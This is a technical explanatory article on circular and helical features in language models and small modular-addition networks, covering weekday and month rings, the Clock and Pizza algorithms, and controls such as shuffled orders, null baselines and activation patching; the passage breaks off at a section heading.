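# How circular and helical features in language models have held up under controls

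## What a circular feature claim asserts and how it can be checked

A circular feature is a pattern inside a neural network in which the values of a concept lie in order around a circle. The standard example is the days of the week. A language model represents each day's name as a different list of numbers, often thousands long. If each list is treated as the coordinates of a point, the seven points, viewed from the right angle, form a ring that runs from Monday through Sunday and back to Monday. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) reported such rings for days and months. Other researchers have reported helices for numbers and a curve for the count of characters in a line of text.

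This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to establish which parts of a trained network hold which information and which parts drive its behaviour. Few people dispute the plots themselves, but there is disagreement about what they are evidence of. A ring in calendar order could come from how a model does calendar arithmetic, from text that often puts "Monday" near "Tuesday", or from an analyst picking it out of a great many plots, and it would look the same in all three cases.

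### From a word to a ring

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each day name is a single token in the three models studied in *Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026). This is part of why days are convenient to study, since each name has one position and one vector. The model turns every token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers (Llama-3.1-8B has 32). Each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result back, so the vector at a given position is a running total. The view of this total as a shared channel, called the residual stream, goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). After the last layer, the model converts the total into logits, one score for each possible next token, and turns these scores into probabilities.

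To look for a ring, an analyst records the activations (the vectors at a chosen layer) at the weekday token in many sentences and usually averages them by day. Averaging leaves seven points in a high-dimensional space. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the next most variable direction at right angles to it, and so on. The analyst can then plot the points in the plane spanned by any two of these components.

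To fit a linear probe, the analyst chooses the circle in advance, numbering the days 0 to 6 and assigning day *d* to the point (cos 2π*d*/7, sin 2π*d*/7), then finds the linear map from activations that comes closest to these points. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns, without such a target, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Engels and colleagues found their circles by grouping similar dictionary directions. The ring was usually in components 2 and 3 of such a group, because component 1 measured a kind of intensity.

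For concepts with many values, analysts also compute a Fourier spectrum, which splits a pattern into waves and gives the strength of each. For example, if the days of a year are numbered from 1 to 365, the spectrum of a weekday representation would show a peak at period 7. A component that follows a sine or cosine of fixed period is called a Fourier feature. Plotting a sine against a cosine of the same period traces a circle.

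All of this only reads the activations. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper that adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, separates such observational methods, which show what a model represents, from interventional ones, which alter an activation and measure the output and so show what the model uses. Three interventions recur:

- Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. Run the model on "Two days from Thursday is", save the activation at "Thursday", insert it at "Monday" in "Two days from Monday is", and see whether the answer moves from Wednesday to Saturday. The usual measure is the logit difference, here the score for "Saturday" minus the score for "Wednesday".
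- Ablation removes a component, by setting it to zero or to its average over many prompts.
- Steering pushes an activation a chosen distance along a direction or a curve, say a third of the way round the arc from Monday to Tuesday.

### Five claims under one sentence

Someone who writes that a model "represents weekdays as a circle" may mean any of the following.

1. The shape is there: in some plane, the seven points lie near a circle in calendar order.
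2. The shape is more than luck, or the statistics of the training text, would give.
3. The model's output depends on it.
4. The model computes by moving along it. To add two days, it turns the point by two sevenths of a circle.
5. The places between the days mean something. Halfway from Monday to Tuesday stands for midnight, perhaps, or for doubt between the two.

Later claims in the list are more ambitious, but they don't strictly build on the earlier ones. A ring that word statistics fully explain may still drive the output, and the arcs could encode the time of day in a model that never does addition on the circle.

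### Presence and luck

Any seven points have some order around their centre, so the main evidence in a plot of the seven days is whether they appear in calendar order. The plot also depends on which plane the analyst picked. Gupta and colleagues avoided choosing a plane by working in the full activation space. They took the average activation for each day, computed the shortest closed tour through the seven averages, and confirmed that it visits the days in calendar order.

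The probability of getting calendar order by chance can be calculated directly, though this calculation does not come from a study. Seven labels can be arranged in seven positions in 7! = 5,040 ways. Rotating or reflecting the ring does not change the order, so dividing by 7 and by 2 gives 6!/2 = 360 distinct orders. If all were equally likely, calendar order would appear with probability 1/360, or 0.28%. For twelve months, there are 11!/2 = 19,958,400 distinct orders.

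A weekday ring that has a 1-in-360 chance of appearing by luck in one plot is much more likely to appear at least once across many plots. Suppose an analyst inspects four planes at each of a model's 32 layers (components 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5, the planes on which Engels and colleagues scored their SAE groups). If the 128 plots were independent, the chance of at least one lucky weekday ring would be 1 − (359/360)^128, or about 30%.

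The 128 looks aren't independent, and this changes the chance of a lucky ring a good deal. Each layer only adds to the running total, so the plot at layer 12 resembles the plot at layer 11, and neighbouring planes share a component. If all 32 layers gave the same picture, there would in effect be four looks, and the chance would drop to 1.1%. No form of dependence can raise it above 128/360, or 36%. The expected number of lucky rings stays at 0.36 throughout, but dependent looks tend to produce them together. A lucky ring at layer 11 would probably appear at layers 10 and 12 as well, so persistence across layers is rather weak evidence against luck. The count of 128 also leaves out the other prompts, token positions and models that analysts try before settling on a plot. Testing the months addresses this worry better than any correction, because 128 independent looks at random orders of twelve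 have only about a 1 in 156,000 chance of producing a lucky ring.

Running many tests without accounting for their number can produce false findings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 demonstration in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotion in a dead fish. The paper does a similar demonstration with BERT, an older language model, using randomly set weights. It correlates every principal component at every layer with the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the correlations have p-values below the usual 0.05 threshold, but none remain significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

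A null baseline is the result an analysis gives when there is nothing to find. For order, the standard one is the shuffled-order control. Researchers reassign the days at random, repeat the whole fit, and count how often a shuffled order fits at least as well as the real one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the p-value as (1 + that count)/(*B* + 1) for *B* shuffles, so the lowest p-value possible with 20 shuffles is about 0.048. For weekdays, one can try all 360 circular orders instead.

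This control matters even more for probes than for plots. Seven points in general position span six dimensions, and a linear probe with access to all six can place the days on a perfect circle in any order. Engels and colleagues gave their probe only the top five components to avoid overfitting. But if those five components held only differences between the seven day averages, a shuffled order would still score an average R² (the share of variance that the fit accounts for) of 5/6, or about 0.83, from the number of dimensions alone. A high score for the calendar order therefore means little unless it is compared with the scores of wrong orders.

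The other guard is to hold out values, for example by fitting the probe on six days and testing where it places the seventh. The seventh day also has to be left out of the centring. If the analyst first subtracts the average of all seven points, the seventh point equals minus the sum of the other six, and a probe that fits those six exactly will place the seventh correctly whatever order the days are given around the circle. Holding out sentences instead of days is easier and more common, but it guards only against a fit that depends on particular sentences. Neither method gives evidence about where the ring came from.

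### Explanations other than luck

A shuffled-order control compares a circular feature only with a random order, so passing it doesn't rule out other explanations that would also produce the correct order. Word statistics are the obvious candidate. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them, and they prove that this kind of symmetry is enough to shape the geometry of word embeddings. A ring that arose this way would pass the shuffled-order control every time.

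Another baseline is to run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network, which shows how much of the result the architecture produces without training. Sometimes that is nearly all of it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that probes for sentiment beat random guessing at every layer of trained BERT, with large effects, but at no layer did they differ significantly from probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies. The paper also tested how well the latitude and longitude of place names could be predicted from Pythia-160m, a small language model. The raw token embeddings already gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to 0.38 after they passed through layers with random weights. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, and that difference is all that can be credited to their training.

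An untrained network has seen no text, so comparing a trained model with it can't show whether a ring comes from the statistics of the training data. Testing that requires a simpler model trained on the same text, such as plain word embeddings or a table of co-occurrence counts. If the simpler model also has the ring, calendar arithmetic isn't needed to explain the ring, though the larger model may still use it.

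*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026), a study of how word categories separate in activation space, shows how much the choice of null matters. The separation looked hundreds of times larger than chance when compared with randomly shuffled categories, but random point clouds with the same covariance and no linguistic content reproduced it to within a factor of 1.1 to 1.75. This second null is strict because it inherits directions that the categories themselves create, so the remaining gap is a lower bound on what the model learned.

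### Use

To test whether the output depends on the ring, researchers change the ring coordinates and as little else as possible. Engels and colleagues replaced the two ring coordinates of one day with the ideal circle point of another, set the rest of the activation to its average, and measured the logit difference. Such a result needs to be compared with controls. Patching the whole layer gives a ceiling for the effect. Patching a PCA subspace of equal dimension shows whether the circle does better than any two directions with high variance, although this comparison is uninformative if the top two components already contain the ring. For steering, the matching control is to add a vector of equal norm (length) in a random direction, which detects effects that come from disturbing the activation at all. A real feature should beat this control easily, because in a space of thousands of dimensions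 a random direction will mostly miss whatever later layers respond to.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions of patching test different things. Inserting a correct activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while inserting a corrupted activation into a correct run tests whether the original was necessary. Ablation also tests necessity, but its results can mislead. Setting an activation to zero may push the model into a state that no text produces, so any damage is weak evidence that the activation was necessary. Nor does a lack of damage show that the activation was unimportant, since backup components may take over. In one case they cite, the backup made up about 70% of the lost effect. They also warn that a patch that harms the model can raise the logit difference by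 lowering the score of the wrong answer, and that any result holds only for the kind of prompt tested.

A successful patch can also be misleading, because it may change the answer by a route the model doesn't normally take. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that this can happen when a direction combines two unrelated parts. One part differs between the two prompts but doesn't affect the output. The other, which they call dormant, could affect the output but is the same in both prompts, so it normally has no effect. Patching along the combined direction activates the dormant part and changes the answer. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, calls for several results together: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, patching in unrelated states does nothing, and all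 of these results hold on new prompts.

### Movement, and the space in between

Even strong evidence that a model uses the ring doesn't show how it computes with it. The model could rotate the day's point around the ring, but it could also treat the ring as seven labels and look up "Monday plus two" in something like a table, or convert the day to an ordinary number, add, and wrap round at seven. Swapping Monday's point for Thursday's changes the answer correctly under all three methods. To support rotation, researchers have to find the step at which the angle turns by the right amount for every starting day and every duration, then show that interfering with that step causes the errors expected from rotation and not from the other two methods. Ablating the plane can help rule rotation out but can't establish it.

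The claim about intermediate points concerns a curve that the analyst fits to the data, which contain only seven clusters. Gupta and colleagues call the belief that every point on such a curve, or manifold, represents a meaningful value the "continuous manifold assumption". Before accepting it, they ask for evidence that intermediate activations occur naturally and that they affect behaviour as an intermediate value would. Steering along the arc tests only the effect on behaviour, because the experimenter creates the intermediate activations.

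The natural-text occupancy test checks whether real sentences produce activations on the arcs between weekdays. Researchers collect many sentences that contain a weekday and project their activations into the plane of the ring. An arc can look occupied when it isn't, because the average of two tight clusters falls between them even if no single activation does. The preceding words can also shift all seven days together, which can put a Monday over an arc without changing its position relative to the other days. Gupta and colleagues correct for this shift by swapping each of the seven day names into the same sentence and subtracting the average of the seven activations. An arc that stays empty after that is evidence only about the sampled text, since an untested sentence might still produce an activation there.

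## Fourier features in small networks trained on modular addition

The standard of evidence for circular features comes from a network that could only add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the network, worked out from its weights how it adds, and then removed parts of it to check their account.

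The network is a one-layer transformer. It reads three tokens (*a*, *b* and an equals sign) and gives a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. An embedding table turns each number into a vector of 128 values. At the equals sign, attention combines the vectors for *a* and *b* in proportions that depend on the two numbers, then passes the result to a multilayer perceptron (MLP) of 512 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs zero if the sum is negative (ReLU). Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but failed on the others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Nanda and colleagues wanted to explain this late jump, which researchers call grokking.

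### Adding by turning

A Fourier spectrum of the embedding table had strong components at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency *k*, the number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113, so counting from 0 to 112 goes *k* times round the circle. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and the network does this with two identities from school trigonometry:

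cos *w*(*a*+*b*) = cos *wa* · cos *wb* − sin *wa* · sin *wb*

sin *w*(*a*+*b*) = sin *wa* · cos *wb* + cos *wa* · sin *wb*

With a modulus of 7 and a frequency of 1, the sum can be done by hand. Each step is 51.4°, so 3 sits at (−0.901, 0.434) and 5 at (−0.223, −0.975). The first identity gives (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975), or 0.62, and the second gives 0.78. The number 1 sits at (0.62, 0.78), which matches the remainder when 3 + 5 = 8 is divided by 7. To read off the answer, the network scores every candidate *c* by cos *w*(*a*+*b*−*c*), which is 1 for the right answer, 0.62 for its neighbours 0 and 2, and negative for the other four.

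With 113 candidates on a single circle, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. At frequency 14, a candidate wrong by 8 still scores 0.998. At frequency 35 it scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. The sum over all five frequencies has one clear peak, at the correct answer. Nanda and colleagues named the method Fourier multiplication, but it is now better known as the Clock algorithm, and researchers have since claimed that large language models add in the same way.

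### The evidence for the Clock

The matrix that maps neurons to logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency, and the remainder has less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. Nanda and colleagues projected the neurons' activity onto these directions and found that cos *w*(*a*+*b*) and sin *w*(*a*+*b*) explained 93.2% to 98.2% of the variance. Five cosine terms explained 95% of the variance in the logits, which number about 1.4 million across all inputs and answers.

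The researchers then ablated frequencies from the logits. Removing any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss (the penalty for putting low probability on the right answer) considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. The loss was already about 0.0000002, so this was a tiny absolute change, but it means the discarded part was not useful. A more telling result came from deleting the ten directions from the MLP neurons' activity, which raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing uniformly among 113 answers.

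Two other measures track the effect of these ablations during training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the logits, and excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only those frequencies are removed. For the first 1,400 passes the network memorised, and restricted loss stayed high. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, although the ordinary training and test losses hardly moved. The network was therefore relying more on the circular features well before its test accuracy jumped. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, says researchers have demonstrated such progress measures most completely for grokking. It adds that the measures usually come from analysing the finished network and are then applied to earlier checkpoints, so researchers have to find a mechanism before they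 can use them to describe how it formed.

The early checkpoints partly serve as an untrained baseline. Restricted loss was high at the start, and the spectrum of the embedding table did not begin to sharpen until later, so the architecture alone did not produce the circles. A short calculation, not in the paper, supports this. If the starting table holds independent Gaussian numbers, the power at each frequency is a sum of 256 squared random values (a sine and a cosine coefficient in each of 128 dimensions). These sums vary by only about 9% from one frequency to the next, so chance would give a nearly flat spectrum rather than six peaks with almost nothing between them.

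Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, each used three or four key frequencies. The frequencies differed between runs, but in every one, deleting the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and deleting all the others lowered it. Nanda and colleagues also varied the modulus, the depth and the amount of training data, and found some version of the algorithm in every network that trained with weight decay (a pressure towards small weights) and generalised. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, matched the algorithm less closely. Their embedding tables were not concentrated on a few frequencies, and in the networks with the lightest dropout the cosine terms explained only 71% to 74% of the variance in the logits.

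### The same circle with a different algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks with a modulus of 59. Some used ordinary attention, and others used fixed attention, which could only add the vectors for *a* and *b* in constant proportions. Both kinds could learn the task perfectly and could place the numbers on circles. But the Clock algorithm has to multiply a coordinate of *a* by a coordinate of *b*, and a network with fixed attention has no easy way to do that.

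The networks with fixed attention used a method that Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza algorithm. It starts from the same circular embeddings and then takes these steps:

1. Average the points for *a* and *b*. The midpoint lies inside the circle, at half the angle of the sum, or directly opposite.
2. Take absolute values of several weighted sums of the midpoint's coordinates, which removes the difference between a point and its opposite. ReLU neurons can do this in pairs, because |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).
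3. Combine the absolute values so that the angle doubles. The approximation |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| ≈ cos 2*t* does this.
4. Score each candidate *c* by |cos *w*(*a*−*b*)/2| · cos *w*(*a*+*b*−*c*).

In the earlier example of 3 + 5 with modulus 7, the midpoint is (−0.56, −0.27), at an angle of 205.7°. Doubling the angle gives 411.4°, and subtracting a full turn leaves 51.4°, the position of 1. The pair 0 + 1 has the same answer, and its midpoint is at 25.7°, on the same line through the centre but on the opposite side. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum modulo 7 lie on one such line, and the regions around these lines are the slices of the pizza.

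The extra factor in step 4 is the length of the midpoint vector. The Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 whichever pair produced it. The Pizza gives it 1 for 4 + 4, 0.62 for 3 + 5 and only 0.22 for 2 + 6. The points for 2 and 6 are almost opposite each other, so their midpoint falls near the centre. Zhong and colleagues used this contrast to define a measure called distance irrelevance. They take the spread of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same *a* − *b*, average it over all values of *a* − *b*, and divide by the spread over all pairs. A low value means the logit depends mostly on how far apart the inputs are, as expected for the Pizza.

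Their other measure, gradient symmetricity, asks how a small change to the embedding of *a* or of *b* would alter a logit. In the Pizza only the sum of the two embeddings matters, so the two effects are identical. In the Clock the effect of changing *a* depends on where *b* is, and they generally differ. For the two networks that the paper studies most closely, the results were:

| Measurement | Fixed attention (Pizza) | Learned attention (Clock) |
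|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only one circle kept | drops to zero at certain values of *a* − *b* | does not depend on *a* − *b* |

With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula explained about 99.2% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's logits. The Clock formula, which is wrong for that network, still explained about 75%. It would explain roughly 80% even in a network that implemented the Pizza algorithm perfectly, because the two formulas differ only by a factor that depends on *a* − *b*. In papers on circular features, a high share of explained variance is therefore weak evidence for a particular algorithm until a rival formula has been fitted. Nanda and colleagues reported 95% for their network's logits, which is above 80% and so favours the Clock, though they had no rival formula to test at the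 time.

Zhong and colleagues also moved networks between the two algorithms by mixing fixed and learned attention. Networks switched from Pizza to Clock as the share of learned attention rose, and wider networks switched at a higher share. The boundary is not absolute, since after several tries they got a very wide network with fully learned attention to learn Pizza.

Only 34.31% of the one-layer networks that solved the task had circular embeddings by the paper's strict criterion, and the share was about 12% or less for networks of two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more tangled curves. Some of the circles that did form contributed little to accuracy. A plot of the fixed-attention network's embeddings would show six good circles, with no sign that some mattered more than others. But three of them gave 99.7% accuracy without the rest, while the other three alone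 gave only 16.7%.

### One geometry or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two implementations of one scheme. They fitted waves to the neurons of MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. Most first-layer neurons responded to the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b* at the same frequency, which is simpler than the products Nanda and colleagues described. Replacing neurons with their fitted waves preserved accuracy across a wide range of training settings.

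Their scheme is an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which says that a number can be identified from its remainders for several divisors. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In the network, each frequency narrows the answer to candidates that sit close together on its circle, and the overlap between frequencies picks out one. The paper proves that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the trained networks followed that pattern. This explains well why networks use a handful of circles, but it doesn't settle what happens within one circle, because both the Clock and the Pizza fit the description.

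The more direct challenge comes from *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), which examines the inputs to the first-layer neurons, grouped by frequency. These inputs would form a circle if attention had already added the angles, but fill a disc if it had only added the vectors. The researchers found a disc in both a Clock network and a Pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues, with two principal components accounting for over 99% of the variance. They then trained 703 networks of each of four architectures, and the neurons of the fixed-attention and learned-attention networks had almost the same distribution of phases (the offsets of their waves). Only an architecture that receives the two embeddings side by side, without adding them, produced a different shape, a torus. The researchers conclude that the Clock is possible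 in theory but does not occur naturally in practice.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The same paper recomputed gradient symmetricity over all 205,379 combinations of inputs and answer, and the measure still separated the two kinds of attention strongly, though not in every network. An appendix also reports that a few neurons in the learned-attention networks carry a wave in *a* + *b*, which the Clock needs and which adding two vectors can't produce. So the two kinds of network seem to begin the computation in nearly the same way but differ in how their outputs depend on the inputs. Finding the same disc in both doesn't establish that the rest of the computation is the same, just as finding the same circle doesn't. Deleting those few neurons and measuring distance irrelevance again would be a better test than another comparison of shapes.

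Other researchers have asked why training produces these waves. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes networks that learn frequencies one at a time, strongest first, and calls a precise explanation of Fourier features an open problem. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that neurons sharing a frequency spread their phases evenly, and that a trained network keeps its perfect accuracy when the researchers replace ReLU with various other functions at test time. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a wide enough network of this kind, with prescribed frequencies and random phases, gives the right sum with probability approaching 1 without fine tuning.

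The pattern also appears outside the original task. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports single-frequency neurons for a generalised form of modular addition, and *Assign and Add* (2026) finds a neuron that closely matches the theoretical wave in a transformer trained on a more complicated arithmetic task. However, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network with just one neuron need not converge to a single frequency.

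### Why the controls were easy here

Researchers could run all 12,769 inputs through the network, so no result depended on a choice of prompts. They knew every correct answer and could work out in advance what each algorithm would output. The network had so few weights that they could read the matrices directly and trace a frequency from the embedding table to the logits. Retraining took little compute, so they could also vary the random seed.

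Word statistics also can't explain the circular features in these networks. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol and can learn that 5 comes after 4 only from the sums, so any circular order must come from the addition task. In a language model, word statistics could also produce a peak in the Fourier spectrum, so a peak doesn't necessarily mean that the model does modular arithmetic.

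The small networks are not a precedent for the claim about the space between points. The task has no input between consecutive integers such as 4 and 5, and training gives no meaning to the arc between them.

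## Weekday and month circles in GPT-2, Mistral and Llama

Word statistics alone could produce a ring of weekdays in a language model, so anyone who finds one has to show separately that the model uses it. Engels and colleagues looked for rings and tested their effects, and they say they were the first to find a circular representation of a concept in a language model that affects its output.

They challenged the linear representation hypothesis, which claims that every feature lies along a single line in activation space and that an activation is a sum of a few features out of a very large number. They disputed only the first claim.

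### Features that do not split

Any plot has two axes, but they may simply show two unrelated features side by side. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into parts *a* and *b* in either of these ways:

- The parts are statistically independent, so that *p*(*a*, *b*) = *p*(*a*)*p*(*b*). Their example is the latitude and longitude of place names.
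- The points fall into separate groups, at least one of which takes up fewer dimensions than the whole. Their example is dog breeds, if each breed has its own direction.

A feature that doesn't split in either way is irreducible. Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so the researchers replaced them with two scores for a two-dimensional cloud of points. For the separability index, they rotated the cloud through 1,000 angles, estimated the mutual information between the two coordinates at each angle, and kept the lowest value. Mutual information measures how much knowing one coordinate reduces uncertainty about the other. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits inside a thin strip whose half-width is a tenth of the points' typical distance from its centre line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

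Neither score uses the names of the days, so a ring in the order Monday, Friday, Wednesday would score exactly as well as one in calendar order. A good score is therefore evidence for two dimensions but not for calendar order. The definition also fits a ring of seven exact points badly. A line through any two of the points contains part of the data, which makes the ring a mixture in the strict sense. If all days were equally common, that part would be two sevenths, and the ring would score 29% under the softened index.

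### Searching a dictionary for rings

Training penalises a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for each direction it uses, so it tends to represent a ring with many directions that each cover a short arc, rather than with two axes that are both active at nearly every point. Neighbouring directions are similar, so to find rings, the researchers grouped the SAE's directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the principal components. On artificial data with two circles hidden in ten dimensions, this procedure recovered both circles.

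The researchers sorted about 25,000 directions from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 groups and inspected roughly 500 by eye. Three groups showed clear rings or curves, one each for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century. For layer 8 of Mistral 7B, they sorted 65,536 directions into about 2,700 groups and inspected roughly 2,000. They found rings for days and months again, but noticed nothing else as clear. The Mistral rings also included "weekend", between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter", between December and January.

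Inspecting 2,500 groups gave far fewer than 2,500 chances to find a weekday ring by luck, because only a group that responds to day names could have shown one. Four principal components give six possible planes, so a random arrangement of one such group would show calendar order in at least one plane with a probability of at most 6/360, or 1.7%. For months, the probability is at most about 3 in 10 million. Both rings appeared in both models, so luck is a poor explanation of the order.

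Engels and colleagues found the day, month and year groups in GPT-2 by eye, then scored all 1,000 groups with their two indices, averaging over up to four planes. When they ranked the groups by the separability index times one minus the mixture index, days came 9th, months 28th and years 15th. When they instead ranked each group by the better of its positions on two separate lists, days came 8th, months 105th and years 12th.

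Three groups named in advance would all land in the top 28 by chance only about twice in 100,000 tries. But the researchers chose these groups because they looked like rings, and points spread around a ring score well on both indices, so the ranking mostly confirms that the scores agree with visual inspection. The other 997 groups in the dictionary are also not a null baseline, because nobody knows which of them have real structure. Groups for the word "such" and for "B" are among the highest-ranked but have no obvious ring. A null baseline would need groups known to lack the structure, such as random clouds with the same covariance. The ranking is more useful for choosing which groups to inspect, though even this depends on an arbitrary choice of rule, since changing the rule moves the months from 28th to 105th.

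### Replacing one day with another

To test whether the models use these circles, Engels and colleagues wrote calendar arithmetic prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". They combined seven days with seven durations for 49 weekday prompts, and twelve months with twelve durations for 144 month prompts. They counted an answer as correct if the right day or month had the highest logit among the valid answers.

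| Model | Rings found through an SAE | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) | Ring patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | days, months, years | 8 | 10 | no |
| Mistral 7B | days, months | 31 | 125 | days and months |
| Llama 3 8B | no SAE search | 29 | 143 | days and months |
| Guessing | | 7 | 12 | |

The clearest plots of the weekday and month circles come from GPT-2, which does no better than guessing on the task. All the evidence that a model uses the circles comes from Mistral and Llama. There is no such evidence for the year curve, because nobody patched it and it didn't come from either of those models.

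The two larger models also make different kinds of errors. Of Mistral's 18 weekday errors, 13 are one day early, which could come from a small error in position on a circle or from counting the starting day as day one. Of Llama's 20 errors, 18 are "Tuesday" or "Thursday", regardless of the right answer. Both models fail on the same arithmetic when the prompt states it as plain modular addition.

The patching experiment had four steps:

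1. Record the activations at the day token for the prompts and keep their top five principal components.
2. Fit a linear probe that maps the five components to the day's ideal point on a circle.
3. Take a prompt about one day, say Monday, and put Thursday's ideal point in place of Monday's. Set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts.
4. Let the model finish, then subtract the logit of the answer for Thursday from the logit of the answer for Monday.

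The researchers compute the new point from the label alone, so no activation from a Thursday prompt enters the model. They ran 294 weekday patches and 1,584 month patches at each layer.

A successful patch gives a negative score because the answer for the new day then has the higher logit. A patch that erased the original day without replacing it would give an average score of zero, as long as information about the day hadn't already reached later tokens. The logits could no longer depend on the original day, and the experiment includes every pair of days in both orders, so the differences would cancel exactly. Because the score compares only two answers, a negative average doesn't guarantee that the new answer has a higher logit than the other five.

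The researchers compared the circle patch with three others. One copied all five components from a run with the new day and left the rest unchanged. Another copied the whole activation at that layer, and a third replaced the whole activation with the average. In the early layers, the circle patch had nearly the same effect as copying the whole activation, especially for weekdays, and it usually did better than copying the five components. The effect faded after layers 15 to 17 because attention heads there copy the day to the final token, so changing it at its original position after that comes too late.

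The circle patch's win over the five-component patch is less impressive than it looks. The probe's plane lies inside those five components, so it can't carry more information about the day than they do. But the five-component patch leaves any other traces of Monday in place, while the circle patch averages them out. Comparing the subspaces themselves would require averaging the rest in both cases.

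In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the fitted ring with the one from the Mistral SAE, projecting the weekday activations into its plane and fitting a probe there. At layer 8 the SAE plane scored −2.01 and the ordinary probe −2.58, or odds of about 7 to 1 and 13 to 1 in favour of the new answer. They then applied both layer-8 probes at layer 6. The ordinary probe scored 0.029, about what erasing the day would give, but the SAE plane still scored −2.32. The ordinary probe seems to have relied partly on directions specific to layer 8, whereas the SAE plane represented the day in both layers.

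Engels and colleagues also placed the point at positions that no day occupies. They tried 21 radii and 100 angles at layer 5 of Mistral, recorded which day got the highest logit, and concluded that the model encodes the day in the angle. The sweep doesn't distinguish a continuous representation from seven separate labels, because a model that compared the point with seven stored directions and picked the best match would also divide the plane into wedges. Gupta and colleagues later measured sensitivity on a similar grid and found seven separate spokes. Engels and colleagues also took the result of a small test with "very early" and "very late" on each day as a sign of continuity.

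The evidence for the arithmetic itself is observational. At layer 25 of Mistral, the final token shows no obvious ring for the answer. When the researchers subtracted everything the starting day and the duration could explain separately, a clear ring of answer days appeared in what was left. They suggested the model might use something like the Clock or Pizza algorithm. A ring of answers is compatible with either, and also with a table lookup whose outputs happen to form a ring.

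### Why a wrong order should be tried

If the probe's five components held only differences between days, a shuffled week would still give an average R² of about 0.83. The seven day averages span six dimensions, so the probe misses any part of the circle that lies along the sixth. Averaged over all possible orders, that part is exactly one sixth of the variance. No order could score below 0.5, because a circle's variance is split equally between two dimensions and losing one direction removes at most half of it. Twelve months span eleven dimensions, so with five components the average R² for a random order would be only 5/11, or about 0.45.

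A random weekday order would probably score below 0.83 on average, because an appendix notes that much of the visible linear structure comes from the duration. Each day appears equally often with each duration, so a component that encodes only the duration doesn't help the probe place the day. If two of the five components were of this kind, a random order would average 3/6. The expected score could lie almost anywhere between a third and five sixths, depending on what the components encode. A shuffled-order control on the same activations and components would measure it.

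The same control would be even more informative for the patches. Researchers could fit the probe to a scrambled week and patch with points from the resulting circle. If those patches moved the answers nearly as well as the original ones, the original patches worked because they carried the identity of the day, which many planes could do. If they failed, the effect would be specific to the calendar plane. Engels and colleagues report neither a shuffled-order control nor a patch in a random plane, either in the main text or in the appendices, which cover synthetic data, clustering thresholds and patches of individual attention heads.

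This gap doesn't cast doubt on the ring itself, which is visible in the top two principal components at many layers, because PCA doesn't use the order of the days. The gap also matters less for the SAE plane. That plane has two dimensions instead of five, so a random order of the days would give an average R² of only a third, and the SAE learned its directions from general text before anyone numbered the days. The −2.01 is therefore better evidence than the −2.58, although its effect is smaller. It still lacks a comparison with another plane that separates the seven days.

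### Whether a patch in a plane can mislead

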